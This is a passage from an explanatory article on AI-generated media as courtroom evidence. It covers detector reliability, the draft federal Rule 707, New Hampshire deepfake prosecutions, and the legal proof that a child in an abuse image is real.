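An expert may report that several detectors agree. If two detectors each have a likelihood ratio of 18 and make their mistakes independently, two flags have a combined ratio of 18 times 18, or 324. An exhibit that started with a 1 percent chance of being fake would then be about 77 percent likely to be fake. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the probability stays at about 15 percent, the same as after one flag.

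Real detectors fall between these extremes. Developers often train on the same public collections, so their detectors can learn the same clues and miss the same fakes. Four of the downloadable audio detectors in the Podonos ranking were trained on one 2019 collection, whose fake voices came from systems built in 2018 or earlier.

Yu and colleagues found a large overlap in the errors of different detectors. If the errors of their ten image detectors were independent, each detector's miss rate implies that all ten should have missed about 23 of the 600 AI images, but all ten missed the same 94. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three-quarters of all 24 systems accepted the image as real. Shared training data is one likely cause, and some fakes are also harder to detect than others. In either case, agreement among several detectors that an image is real is much weaker evidence than their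 number suggests.

Systems of different kinds miss fewer of the same images. Gemini, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94 images that every image detector had missed. But treating an image as fake whenever either of two systems flagged it also combined their false positives. Pairing an image detector with a general-purpose model in this way improved on the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairings.

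Running many detectors also makes it tempting to report only the convenient result. If ten detectors each flagged 5 percent of genuine items and erred independently, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one flagged a given genuine exhibit. An opponent could run all ten and report only that flag in court. The other side should ask for the results of every detector the expert tried, including those that found nothing.

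Evidence from outside the picture or sound is much more likely to be independent. For example, phone records showing that no call took place cannot share a detector's training data.

### Whether detection can keep up

Shira Anderson of OpenAI forecasts that no scientific method will exist for detecting AI images, which Brinsa calls "a prediction, not a proof". Hany Farid's trouble with his own tools supports her forecast, as does Liang and colleagues' finding that no type of video detector worked consistently across generators.

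Audio detectors, by contrast, improved in the Podonos ranking during 2026. Two of the eight systems ranked in May were right at least 95 percent of the time, compared with 13 of 28 in October. Over the same months, the leading system's error rate fell from 1.95 to 0.07 percent, according to Selvarajan and colleagues, whose company benefits from the comparison. Ding and colleagues' retraining experiment also shows that a fairly small set of new images can restore much of a detector's accuracy.

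Experts also disagree about whether better generators must be harder to detect. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) trained three detectors on videos from one generator at a time and tested them on videos from the others. Higher-quality generators were not consistently harder to detect. Liang and colleagues found that detectors tended to rate clips as less fake when the clips stayed closer to the original image and were steadier from frame to frame. Both findings can be true, because a generator may improve the parts of a video that people notice and still leave traces that software can measure.

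Much of the disagreement about detectors depends on the setting. A bank screening calls can retrain its detector every month and accept that a few fakes get through. A court has one exhibit, often doesn't know which generator might have made it, and may be dealing with a forger who chose the newest one. A detector that can't recognize that generator's output until six months later is no use at the trial.

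Courts have one advantage over banks because they keep their exhibits. An expert could run a recording from 2026 through a detector built in 2028 and trained on output from 2026 generators. This would help most in slow cases and in appeals or petitions based on new evidence. It would work only if someone had preserved the earliest copy of the file, because later software may not be able to recover traces that compression has removed.

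## The draft US federal rule on AI results offered without an expert

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close a gap in the evidence rules. An expert who relies on a detector must convince the judge that the software is reliable, but a police officer who runs the same software and shows the jury the printout may not have to.

### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 lets a witness with the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education give an expert opinion. The party calling the witness must first persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

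- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested five questions a judge can ask about a method's reliability, none of them decisive alone. They are whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists generally accept it.

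Judges already ask these questions about AI tools. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted an account of two examples. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a damages expert in a Delaware patent case used two programs to score the importance of the patents. He could not explain how the first program calculated its scores. He understood the second, but gave equal weight to each of its inputs, including the number of inventors named on a patent, without saying why that number mattered to a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony.

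In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York trust dispute had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but could not remember the prompt he had used. The judge entered the same question several times and got a different figure each time. The court found nothing in the record to show that Copilot was reliable.

### How the same result can avoid the test

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with sending his employer a fake video of a colleague taking drugs. An officer uploads a copy to a commercial detector and prints the result, "97% AI-generated". The officer does not know how the detector works.

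Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, but the officer can claim to be reporting only what the software printed. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help the defence either. Furman explains that it exists to allow cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", but only enough for a reasonable juror to find that it does. Under Rule 902(13), a signed certificate can replace the witness who would authenticate the printout.

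A careful judge could treat the printout as expert opinion and apply Rule 702 anyway, but no rule clearly provides for this. The committee decided against changing Rule 702 itself, partly because it had amended that rule in 2023.

### The version published in 2025

The first public draft was two sentences long, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* shows. It applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same result would have had to meet them. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments" but did not define that term.

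The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the 16 February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated", which could cover faxes, emails and copies of a phone's contents. The American Association for Justice (2026), a trial lawyers' group, argued that the rule was too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording fits the problem better, as an example that federal public defender Nicole Owens gave the committee shows. Police use a program called Cellebrite to copy phones. An exact copy of someone's messages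 may need no expert, but the program's inference about that person's main contacts is the kind of opinion an analyst would give.

Some commenters wanted the rule to require notice, so the other side would have time to find its own expert. Others feared that the rule would let parties avoid calling an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, liked the draft's goals but thought its wording would bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

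A witness at the January hearing wanted separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language written for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)). Capra answered that judges would then apply one test to a program when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. That seems right, because an expert's involvement does not change the program's reliability.

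### The redraft of May 2026

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence", as a 2020 federal statute defines it |
| Exemption | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Test | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out Rule 702's four requirements |
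| Expert | Not mentioned as a requirement | Ordinarily required to show reliability |
| Notice | None in the text | Reasonable notice, or the evidence is inadmissible |

The committee also considered requiring an expert in every case, either only to satisfy the judge or also to testify before the jury. It preferred the middle option in the table, which lets a judge accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests, "in exceptional circumstances".

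The redraft requires the proponent to "provide" an expert. Roth understood this to mean that a sworn statement to the judge could be enough. If so, jurors could see a printout without the defence being able to cross-examine an expert. The committee's note tells judges to consider warning jurors that a machine's result may be wrong, but this is a much weaker protection than cross-examination.

Roth also wanted to let judges excuse late notice for a good reason, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary. Draft Rule 901(c) allows this, but the redraft of Rule 707 doesn't.

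### A decision to wait

The committee agreed in May 2026 that the changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one. It put off the redraft until the October meeting in Boston, where experts were to discuss it along with Rule 901(c). The committee that supervises the drafting of all the federal rules also took no action on Rule 707 in June. Bloomberg Law calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

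Published accounts report no formal decision on Rule 707 since the Boston meeting. Law360 links the delay to worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### A printout that says "97% AI-generated"

The redraft would probably cover the officer's printout, because a detector makes a prediction, which fits the definition of AI, and a person who testified that the video was synthetic would have to meet Rule 702. The prosecution would have to give notice and then ordinarily provide an expert. The officer is not an expert, so the court would probably exclude the printout immediately.

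Suppose the prosecution then finds an examiner who has studied the detector. The committee's note lists what the judge should usually consider.

**Sufficient data.** The judge should ask whether the detector's training data represent the material in the case. Here, those data should include genuine phone videos sent through messaging apps and fakes from generators available when the video was made. If the officer uploaded a screen recording to the detector, the examiner should repeat the test on the earliest copy.

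The prosecution would probably have the most trouble showing that the detector had been validated on similar media. Detectors that had scored well on researchers' own collections did much worse on video circulating online, so a company's results on clean, full-length clips would be weak evidence of how its detector performs on a compressed copy. The detector must also suit the kind of alteration alleged. If the man allegedly used AI to add drugs to a genuine video, a detector tested only on swapped faces would not be suitable.

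One question in the note is whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated the system. The independent test by Chandra and colleagues would not help the prosecution, because it did not name the companies whose detectors it scored. The note also mentions research licences, which would let outsiders run the detector on large numbers of recordings of known origin.

**Access for the other side.** The defence should get the kind of information it would get from a human expert. A login would let it repeat the officer's test but would not show how the company trained the detector. If the company had updated the software since the officer's test, the repeat might give a different result. The note therefore covers what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the result. The officer should have saved the exact file, the date and the software's version number.

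**Error rate.** The judge needs to know how often the detector gives genuine videos of this kind a score of 97 or more, based on a large enough test. Suppose the company tested the detector on 30 genuine phone videos and it flagged none. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine video in ten would do the same about 4 percent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence would take more than 300 genuine videos with none flagged.

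The examiner may be unable to say which features of the video produced the score. Under the note, a judge should usually reject a process nobody can explain, but the proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and prove a low error rate. Another article the committee reprinted, by Rewald and Simon, proposes an "explainable-enough" standard based on a record of how someone used the tool. Such a record would help the defence repeat the officer's test, but getting the same result would not prove it correct, because a detector can repeat the same error.

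With an expert, the exhibit would probably fail on validation and error rate. If it passed, the expert should give jurors the error rates instead of the 97 percent figure, because many jurors would take that figure as the probability that the video is fake.

The redraft's title limits it to AI evidence "presented at trial". Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether an exhibit is admissible is not bound by most evidence rules. A judge deciding whether a recording is authentic under draft Rule 901(c) could therefore consider a detector's score that jurors would never see. The score would have the same weaknesses, and the judge might have no expert to point them out.

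### AI-enhanced video in a Washington murder case

Rulings on other forensic tools suggest how a court might treat the printout. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge in Washington State excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI. The video showed part of a shooting outside a bar near Seattle, in which Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people. A videographer hired by the defence had sharpened the footage with software from Topaz Labs. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution objected that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original.

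Washington uses the older *Frye* test, which asks whether specialists in the field generally accept a method. Judge Leroy McCullough found that forensic video analysts did not accept this use of AI. He also thought the enhanced video would confuse the jury and lead to a long side dispute about the software. Many video editors use such tools, but they use them to make a picture look good, and a court needs to know what the camera recorded. Likewise, a detector's popularity with banks or news organisations would be weak evidence that it suits a trial.

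Puloka's lawyers had a witness, so a rule like 707 would not have applied. The witness could operate the software but could not show that the detail it added was accurate, and the officer with the printout would not be able to either. In the Pikesville case, Catalin Grigoras could explain the measurements behind his opinion, and the judge ruled his report admissible.

*Puloka* also shows that strict tests can work against defendants. Under the redraft, a defendant too poor to hire an expert could not show jurors a detector's result on the prosecution's video, except in exceptional circumstances. This is usually reasonable because many detectors are unreliable, but a wealthier defendant with a similar result could pay an expert to defend it.

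### Whether the existing rules are enough

Elizabeth Shapiro told the committee that the Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. She said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. At the January hearing, a witness said that a search that month had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules).

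That search would have missed facial recognition as well as the officer's printout, because a detector classifies a file and doesn't generate anything. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases, and Owens said that federal defenders were seeing such results. Capra cited a lawsuit in which untrained officers had used a facial recognition match from a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets. But the ruling let a failure-to-train claim against the police department proceed, and did not decide what jurors could hear.

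Rule 611 is also a weak basis for a reliability test, because it deals mainly with the order of evidence and the questioning of witnesses. Rule 901(b)(9) is more relevant because it concerns whether a system gives accurate results, but it sets a low threshold. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for Rule 901(b)(9) to be abolished. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal through federal court opinions on the rule from January 2020 to April 2026. Published opinions are an incomplete guide, because a judge usually writes one only when somebody objects, so there would probably be none if a defence lawyer let in the officer's printout without objecting.

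The redraft would keep Rule 901(b)(9) but make it matter less. Under its note, AI evidence that satisfies Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies 901(b)(9), but satisfying 901(b)(9) alone is not enough. Uslaner and Goldstein (2026), in *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners*, describe the approach as a familiar framework applied to AI. Judges have excluded AI results under that framework, as in *Jackson*, which is the strongest argument that they could manage without a new rule.

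But in *Jackson* an expert testified, so Rule 702 clearly applied. A judge who wanted to exclude the officer's printout today could probably find a way. If the judge admitted it, the defendant would have to persuade an appeals court that this was an abuse of discretion, and could not point to a rule that plainly required proof that the detector worked.

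## The New Hampshire deepfake prosecution that ended in acquittal

When making or sharing a deepfake is the crime, the prosecutor has to persuade jurors that a recording is false. New Hampshire first attempted this in *State v. Cole*. Prosecutors accused Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider popular on social media, of changing what a police officer said in a video. In September 2026, a jury found him not guilty on both felony counts, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

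### What the prosecution had to prove

Prosecutors charged Cole under section 638:26-a of the state's Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA), which took effect on 1 January 2025. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* sets out the text. A jury can convict only if it finds each of these elements beyond a reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant created, distributed or presented a likeness of a person, in any medium.
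2. That person is identifiable.
3. Someone "digitally altered" the person's face, body or voice.
4. As a result, the person appears to be someone else, or to say or do something that he or she never said or did.
5. The defendant acted "knowingly".
6. The defendant's purpose was to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort the person, or to harm the person's finances or reputation in some other way.

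The offence is a class B felony, which in New Hampshire carries up to seven years in prison. If the fake leads to the person's arrest, the maker commits a separate felony and must repay the cost of the person's defence. The Texas informant whose false recording led to an innocent person's indictment might have faced a similar charge in New Hampshire if the recording was digitally altered and led to an arrest.

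The statute defines artificial intelligence, but none of the six elements mentions it, so a person can commit the offence by cutting up a genuine recording with ordinary editing software. In the Pikesville case, the expert could not tell whether AI or a human editor had made the clip. That uncertainty would not have prevented a conviction under this law.

The prosecution also does not have to show that the fake was convincing or fooled anyone. A clearly labeled clip could still qualify, although the label would help the defendant argue that it was a joke.

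The offence covers only people who distribute a fake "knowingly", and New Hampshire's criminal code generally applies a stated mental state to every element of an offence. The prosecution therefore has to prove both that the clip is false and that the defendant knew it. Someone who distributed the clip believing it was genuine should not be guilty.

### The allegation about the officer's voice

The clip appeared on 14 February 2025 on an Instagram account in Cole's name and on a Facebook page associated with him. The Laconia Daily Sun described it in October 2025, when it was still online. In it, a man sits on a bench at the Laconia police station while an officer asks why he had been "taking off" up a hill towards Weirs Beach and whether he knew the people with him. The officer then calls him the best at what he does and says, "I actually really enjoy watching your videos". In the caption,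 the poster asked whether the officer would be their valentine.

According to the indictments, the pictures came from the officer's body camera, and someone had digitally altered his voice to make him seem to say things he had not said. A grand jury indicted Cole on 19 September 2025 for creating, distributing and presenting the fake voice. He pleaded not guilty.

A body camera had recorded the real conversation, which gave the prosecution an advantage that Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, lacked. If the police still had the original with its sound, jurors could listen to both versions. A sentence that appeared only in the clip would be strong evidence of alteration, however good the imitation. The officer could also testify that he had never praised Cole's riding. Neither kind of evidence depends on a detector. The newspaper's two pretrial reports mention no forensic expert for either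 side.

The defence could still ask how the police had stored the original and whether it was complete. In *DeMissie*, the police answered a similar challenge with a sworn statement from the person who ran their system. The Laconia police declined to release the original footage before trial, according to The Laconia Daily Sun, so the public could not make the comparison.

Proving that someone altered the clip would not prove who did it. Posting from Cole's accounts would support a charge of distributing the fake, but a friend or an editor could have made it. Since the statute covers creating, distributing and presenting, a prosecutor who can prove distribution doesn't have to identify the maker. It then matters more whether the distributor knew the clip was fake, though the man on the bench would be well placed to know what the officer had really said to him.

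The officer's identity may also have needed proof. A camera worn on an officer's chest films the other person, so viewers mostly hear the officer rather than see him. The newspaper wrote that the man was "presumably" talking to the officer named in the indictment. Colleagues would recognise the officer, but a stranger on Instagram might not, and the statute doesn't define "identifiable".

### The satire defence

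Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun in late 2025 that the legislature had not meant the law to cover his conduct, which she called "clearly protected as satire or parody" under the state and federal constitutions. Her argument concerned the clip's purpose, so it could succeed even if jurors were certain that the voice was altered. The prosecution still had to prove the alteration, because a not-guilty plea formally disputes every element.

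The statute exempts satire, news reports that clearly question a fake's authenticity, online services that host other people's posts, and media outlets paid to run election advertisements. It also exempts recordings that depend substantially on a person's skill at impersonating someone else "without reliance on artificial intelligence", which could apply if a human mimic had dubbed the officer's voice. Whether AI made a voice can therefore matter under this law, and determining that is much harder than showing that the sound differs from the original.

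The exemptions in the deepfake law don't specify who has the burden of proof. New Hampshire's criminal code distinguishes a defence, which the state must disprove beyond a reasonable doubt, from an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence. The deepfake law uses neither label. Suppose jurors think there is a 40 percent chance that a clip is satire and have no doubt about anything else. They would have to acquit if the state must disprove satire, but convict if the defendant must prove it.

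People often mock officials in order to embarrass them, so a satirical clip can meet the purpose element and still be exempt. The assistant county attorney, Alexander Smeaton, told The Laconia Daily Sun that Cole had used AI to "humiliate and harass one of our police officers for likes on social media". Humiliating someone is close to embarrassing them, which is on the statute's list, but getting likes isn't on it. A defendant may have wanted only to amuse his followers while knowing that the officer would be embarrassed. That knowledge isn't enough under New Hampshire's code, where acting with a purpose means having the result as a conscious aim.

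The officer's apparent words in the clip could support either side. He appears to gush over a man he has just been questioning, but he doesn't insult anyone or admit to a crime. A juror could see the clip as an obvious joke or as an attempt to make the officer look ridiculous in front of his colleagues.

The constitutional argument had some support in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a made-up, humiliating interview with the preacher Jerry Falwell, and a jury found that nobody could reasonably have believed it. The US Supreme Court held that Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress. The comparison would be weaker for a fake voice over real police footage, because viewers may believe it. Smeaton said he was confident that the law was constitutional.

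### What the acquittal leaves open

Cole rejected an offer from the prosecution that Smeaton called reasonable. The newspaper expected jury selection to begin on 22 June 2026, but the verdict came in September, about nineteen months after the clip appeared.

Jurors don't give reasons for a not-guilty verdict, and they don't all need to have the same doubt. One may have thought the clip was satire, another may have doubted that Cole meant to embarrass the officer, and a third may have wanted better evidence about the voice. The verdict doesn't establish that the audio was genuine, or that Cole was guilty and escaped conviction.

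*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links the case to the difficulty of proving that AI made something when synthetic media look almost real. That difficulty is serious in other cases, but *Cole* is a poor example of it because the state did not have to prove that AI was involved, and the allegation rested on a difference between the clip and footage the police had recorded.

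The state can't appeal an acquittal, so this case won't lead to a New Hampshire Supreme Court ruling on how far the satire exemption reaches, who must prove that it applies, or whether the law is constitutional. Future defendants can raise all three questions again.

### A Pennsylvania allegation that fell apart

In Pennsylvania, police publicly called a video a deepfake before they had good evidence that it was. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County charged Raffaela Spone with harassing three girls through anonymous messages. The girls were at a local cheerleading gym where Spone's daughter had trained. Police alleged that Spone had altered images of the girls, including a video that seemed to show one of them vaping. News organisations around the world repeated the claim and called her the "deepfake cheerleader mom". Spone denied making any deepfakes.

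Police had traced the phone numbers behind the messages to an internet address at Spone's home. Like the email records in the Pikesville case, this helped identify who had sent the material but gave almost no evidence of how it was made.

The evidence that the video was fake was much weaker. The investigating officer had apparently reached his conclusion by watching it. Journalists consulted specialists, who thought it was probably real. Face-swapping software at the time struggled when something passed in front of a face, as a hand and vapour do in a vaping video.

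A denial by someone in the video is also limited evidence that it is fake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 people shown in a fake would deny that it was real, and that 60 of every 100 people shown in a real but embarrassing video would too. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then about 1.6. If one in a hundred such accusations concerned a true deepfake, which may be too high a rate for a private dispute in 2020, a denial would raise the probability of a deepfake only from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

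In May 2021 The Washington Post reported that prosecutors had admitted they could not prove the video was fake. They dropped that allegation, which had made Spone famous, so her trial dealt only with the charges over the messages. A jury convicted her of harassment offences in March 2022, and she appealed.

The harassment charges did not depend on the video being fake, so nobody had to prove that it was before the announcement. Under a law like New Hampshire's, prosecutors would have had to prove digital alteration, and the charge should have failed if the video was real. But that protection comes late, because police need only probable cause to make an arrest, and an officer's sincere opinion that a video looks fake might persuade a magistrate. By the time a jury hears from an expert, the accused may have been known as a forger for a year or more.

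A prosecutor can reduce that risk with little effort by looking for the earliest copy of the video before announcing anything. In a case like Spone's, the prosecutor would ask who filmed the girl, who received the clip first and whether it had appeared on someone's account. If a copy dated before the dispute turned up on a friend's phone, the deepfake theory would be very hard to defend.

### An AI voice that the defendant admitted commissioning

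Fifteen months before the *Cole* verdict, another jury in the same Laconia courthouse acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant who admitted being behind a synthetic recording. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Joe Biden's. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told them to save their vote for November. Kramer testified that he had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

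Prosecutors did not need a detector, a device search or an expert on breathing patterns to prove the audio was synthetic. They charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. Several county attorneys had brought the charges, which the courts combined into one trial, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

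The dispute was about other facts. Biden had asked the Democratic National Committee to move New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and had not put his name on the ballot, though he won through write-in votes. Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the party had not approved. On the impersonation charges, his lawyers pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

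Kramer also testified that he wanted to warn the public about the growing use of AI in campaigns, calling the project "my one good deed this year". He had previously worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but that campaign denied any involvement. NHPR reports that he made the calls appear to come from a prominent local Democrat. He may have done this to deceive voters or to make the warning realistic.

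Ramer writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence's legal arguments. That is a reasonable guess, but the verdict is equally consistent with jurors believing the warning story or sharing the defence's anger at the national party. After the acquittal, Kramer still faced a $6 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed in September 2024, which he said he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

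Prosecutors could not have used the deepfake law against Kramer, because it took effect almost a year after the calls. Even if it had applied, his admission would not have been enough. The state would still have had to prove that he meant to embarrass or harm Biden, and the calls were aimed mainly at voters. Jurors who believed he wanted to warn the public, or even to keep Democrats at home, could have found the voice entirely synthetic and still acquitted him.

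## Proving that a child in an image is real

In American cases about sexual images of children, prosecutors have usually had to show that the child is real, whereas the New Hampshire prosecutors in *State v. Cole* had to show that a recording was false. Courts have been ruling on how prosecutors can prove this for more than twenty years, longer than for any other offence that depends on an item's origin. US statutes call these images "child pornography", though many judges now prefer "child sexual abuse material".

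### Why the Supreme Court protected wholly virtual images

American governments can ban obscene sexual material, which *Miller v. California* (1973) defines as work that, taken as a whole, appeals to a morbid interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children without proving obscenity, because making the images abuses a child and circulating them prolongs the harm.

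In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor. An adult-entertainment trade association sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the extension down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that *Ferber* rested on how the images were made, and that a wholly virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

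The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse and that they sustained the market for images of real children. The Court found the links to actual abuse too indirect. It also found the market argument implausible, since few producers would risk prison for abusing real children if computer images sold equally well.

The government also argued that it had to ban both kinds because nobody could reliably tell them apart. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

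As a fallback, the government argued that the law only required defendants to prove that their images were lawful. The Court replied that this would raise "serious constitutional difficulties". Someone who did not make a picture may be unable to find out who is in it or whether that person exists. If the government found the question hard, an innocent possessor would find it at least as hard.

The 1996 law gave some defendants an affirmative defence only if they could show that the images had been made with adults. The defence did not cover people charged with possession, or people whose images came entirely from a computer. The Court did not decide whether a more complete defence would have made the law constitutional.

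In a partial dissent in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2002) worried that people caught with real images would escape conviction by claiming that the images were computer-generated. She accepted that perhaps no defendant had yet succeeded with this claim, but thought the technology was improving fast enough to make the fear reasonable. She would have upheld the ban on virtual images by reading its phrase "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

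### What Congress wrote in 2003

Congress passed the PROTECT Act the next year, after finding that defendants were challenging the origin of images much more often. The act adopted O'Connor's phrase, widened the affirmative defence and created a new obscenity offence. Prosecutors now have several possible charges, and each treats an image's origin differently.

| Charge | What the prosecution must prove about the image | What the defendant can prove |
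|---|---|---|
| Real minor: sections 2251 and 2252, and section 2256(8)(A) | Making it involved a real minor | Needs only a reasonable doubt |
| Indistinguishable image: section 2256(8)(B) | An ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor | That no actual minor was used |
| Altered image: section 2256(8)(C) | It appears to show an identifiable real minor | No defence based on virtual origin |
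| Obscene image: section 1466A | It depicts a minor and is obscene; the minor need not exist | No defence based on origin |

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* contains the three versions of section 2256(8). The "indistinguishable" version excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

Section 2252A(c) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains the affirmative defence, which now covers possession. A defendant can use it by proving either that everyone shown was an adult or that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. He must give notice, including the substance of any expert evidence, at least 14 days before trial. If he misses the deadline, the judge must normally bar the defence.

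Suppose jurors think there is a 60 percent chance that a picture shows a real child, and are sure that an ordinary viewer would think it does. If the charge requires a real minor, they must acquit. If the charge relies on the "indistinguishable" definition, the defendant has to persuade them that the picture is probably synthetic. They think there is only a 40 percent chance of that, so they would convict.

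The defence is easiest to use for the person who made the image, who may still have the prompt and settings needed to reproduce it. Someone who downloaded the same picture has only the file, and a detector's score would be weak support. So although the wider defence formally addresses the Court's complaint about possession, it does little to solve the problem the Court identified for people who did not make the images. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the 2003 definition is constitutional.

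AI training raises another problem that Congress did not foresee. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. A prosecutor could argue that a generator trained on these images makes its pictures "using" actual minors, which would defeat the defence. A defendant could answer that the phrase refers only to children shown in the picture. No published ruling appears to settle this.

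### Pictures made from a real child's photograph

In 2002 the Court did not consider altered images of real children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law. It remarked that such images harm the children shown and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*.

Section 2256(9) defines an identifiable minor as someone recognisable as an actual person, by face or by a feature such as a birthmark, whose image as a minor was used to make the picture. The prosecution must connect the picture to a real person, most obviously through the source photograph, but does not have to prove the child's name. If police find both the photograph and the altered version on one device, how the software works hardly matters.

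Not all state laws covered such pictures. In October 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court held that generating nude images of real children with AI was not a crime of child exploitation under state law before 2025, according to The Denver Gazette's *Colorado justices decide pre-2025 law did not criminalize AI-generated child porn* (2025). The case concerned a teenager's conduct in 2023. By the time of the ruling, the legislature had passed a law against "highly realistic" fakes, but too late to apply to him. North Carolina's definition of an identifiable minor is nearly the same as the federal one, and the state also requires no proof of identity, according to the UNC School of Government.

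### Whether jurors can decide from the picture alone

After *Free Speech Coalition*, defendants argued that the prosecution needed an expert, or a victim police had identified, to prove that a child was real. Appeals courts mostly rejected this. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the Tenth Circuit held that the Supreme Court had created no such requirement and that jurors could still distinguish real images from virtual ones. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits have also let jurors rely on the pictures themselves.

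The Eighth Circuit returned to the question in February 2025. Clint Schram had run four websites where users shared links to abuse images, and a jury had convicted him of advertising them. Both sides agreed that the charges required real children. On appeal, Schram argued that the prosecution had not proved the children were real, and cited web pages about advances in computer-generated imagery.

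In *United States of America v. Clint Robert Schram*, Judge Arnold (2025) upheld the convictions because jurors had seen excerpts and could decide for themselves. The web pages showed that software could create realistic people, but not how accurately jurors can tell such images from real ones, which Arnold thought was the relevant question. He also repeated an older holding that the government does not have to disprove a speculative claim that a child is virtual. The Iowa courts applied much the same reasoning to Max Amyda's claim that a video might be a deepfake.

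Connecticut reached the same result a year later. In *State v. Dore*, released in February 2026, the Connecticut Appellate Court reviewed the case of a man whom a judge sitting without a jury had convicted of possessing images seized from his home in 2016. State law covered only images of real children. The appeals court held that the prosecution needed no expert to prove the children were real, and found the evidence sufficient. That evidence was the defendant's statements to police, the file names, testimony from witnesses including a paediatrician, and the trial judge's own viewing of the images.

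A paediatrician can estimate how old a child looks, but a good synthetic image would lead to the same estimate. File names and the defendant's statements are more useful if they show where he got the files and what he believed they were, though he could have been wrong about whether a stranger's upload was real.

Both courts applied a lenient standard. An appeals court reviewing a conviction asks only whether a reasonable juror or judge could have found the fact beyond a reasonable doubt. Neither ruling shows that people are good at telling real children from synthetic ones.

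### Old files and current generators

Jurors could still rely on the picture itself to decide whether a child was real in 2026, but the cases applying that rule involved files that predate today's software. Ordinary users could not make photorealistic pictures from a typed description until about 2022. Prosecutors charged Schram in 2020, and police seized Richard Dore's computer in 2016. Arnold acknowledged that the Eighth Circuit "may someday have to revisit our precedent".

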